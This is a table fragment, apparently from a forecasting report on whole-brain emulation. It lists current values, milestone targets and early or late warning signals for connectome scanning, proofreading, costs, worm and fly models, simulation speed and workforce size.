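| Largest continuous mammal scan | About 1 mm³ | 500 mm³, a whole mouse brain | Later: the NIH programme misses its 2028 goal of 17 mm³ |
| Proofreading hours per mm³ of mammal brain | About 14,900 (projected) | About 170, for 10,000 people to finish a human brain in ten years | Earlier: software completes hundreds of thousands of mammal neurons with few staff |
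| Connectome cost per neuron | About $100 in larval zebrafish | $14 for a $1 billion mouse; $1.16 for a $100 billion human | Later: mouse costs stay near $1,000 |
| Share of an adult animal's neurons recorded at once | About half, in an immobilised worm | 90%, with every spike | Earlier: models no longer need recordings from the same animal |
| Worm model built from wiring | Predicts responses worse than guessing the average | Predicts new worms' responses about as well as real worms predict one another's | Later: models still fail with data from thousands of worms |
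| Fly model | 7 of 15 known pathways; one kind of learning | All five tests, including learning and individual differences | Later: no convincing fly or fish by 2034 |
| Level of detail | Levels 4 to 6 (assumed) | Removal experiments on a whole animal agree on a level | Later for all three technologies: level 7 or finer |
| Synapse-seconds simulated per second | 400–740 billion | 170 trillion, with learning switched on | Earlier: a long run with a separate, changeable value for every synapse |
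| Hardware cost of one hour of a simple human model | $23,000–$30,000 | Less than a person or an AI system charges for the same work | Earlier: the price of fast memory falls sharply |
| People working directly on emulation | Fewer than 500, by the estimate of Zanichelli and colleagues | Several thousand, with a budget for a human brain | Earlier for all three technologies: one funder commits tens of billions of dollars |
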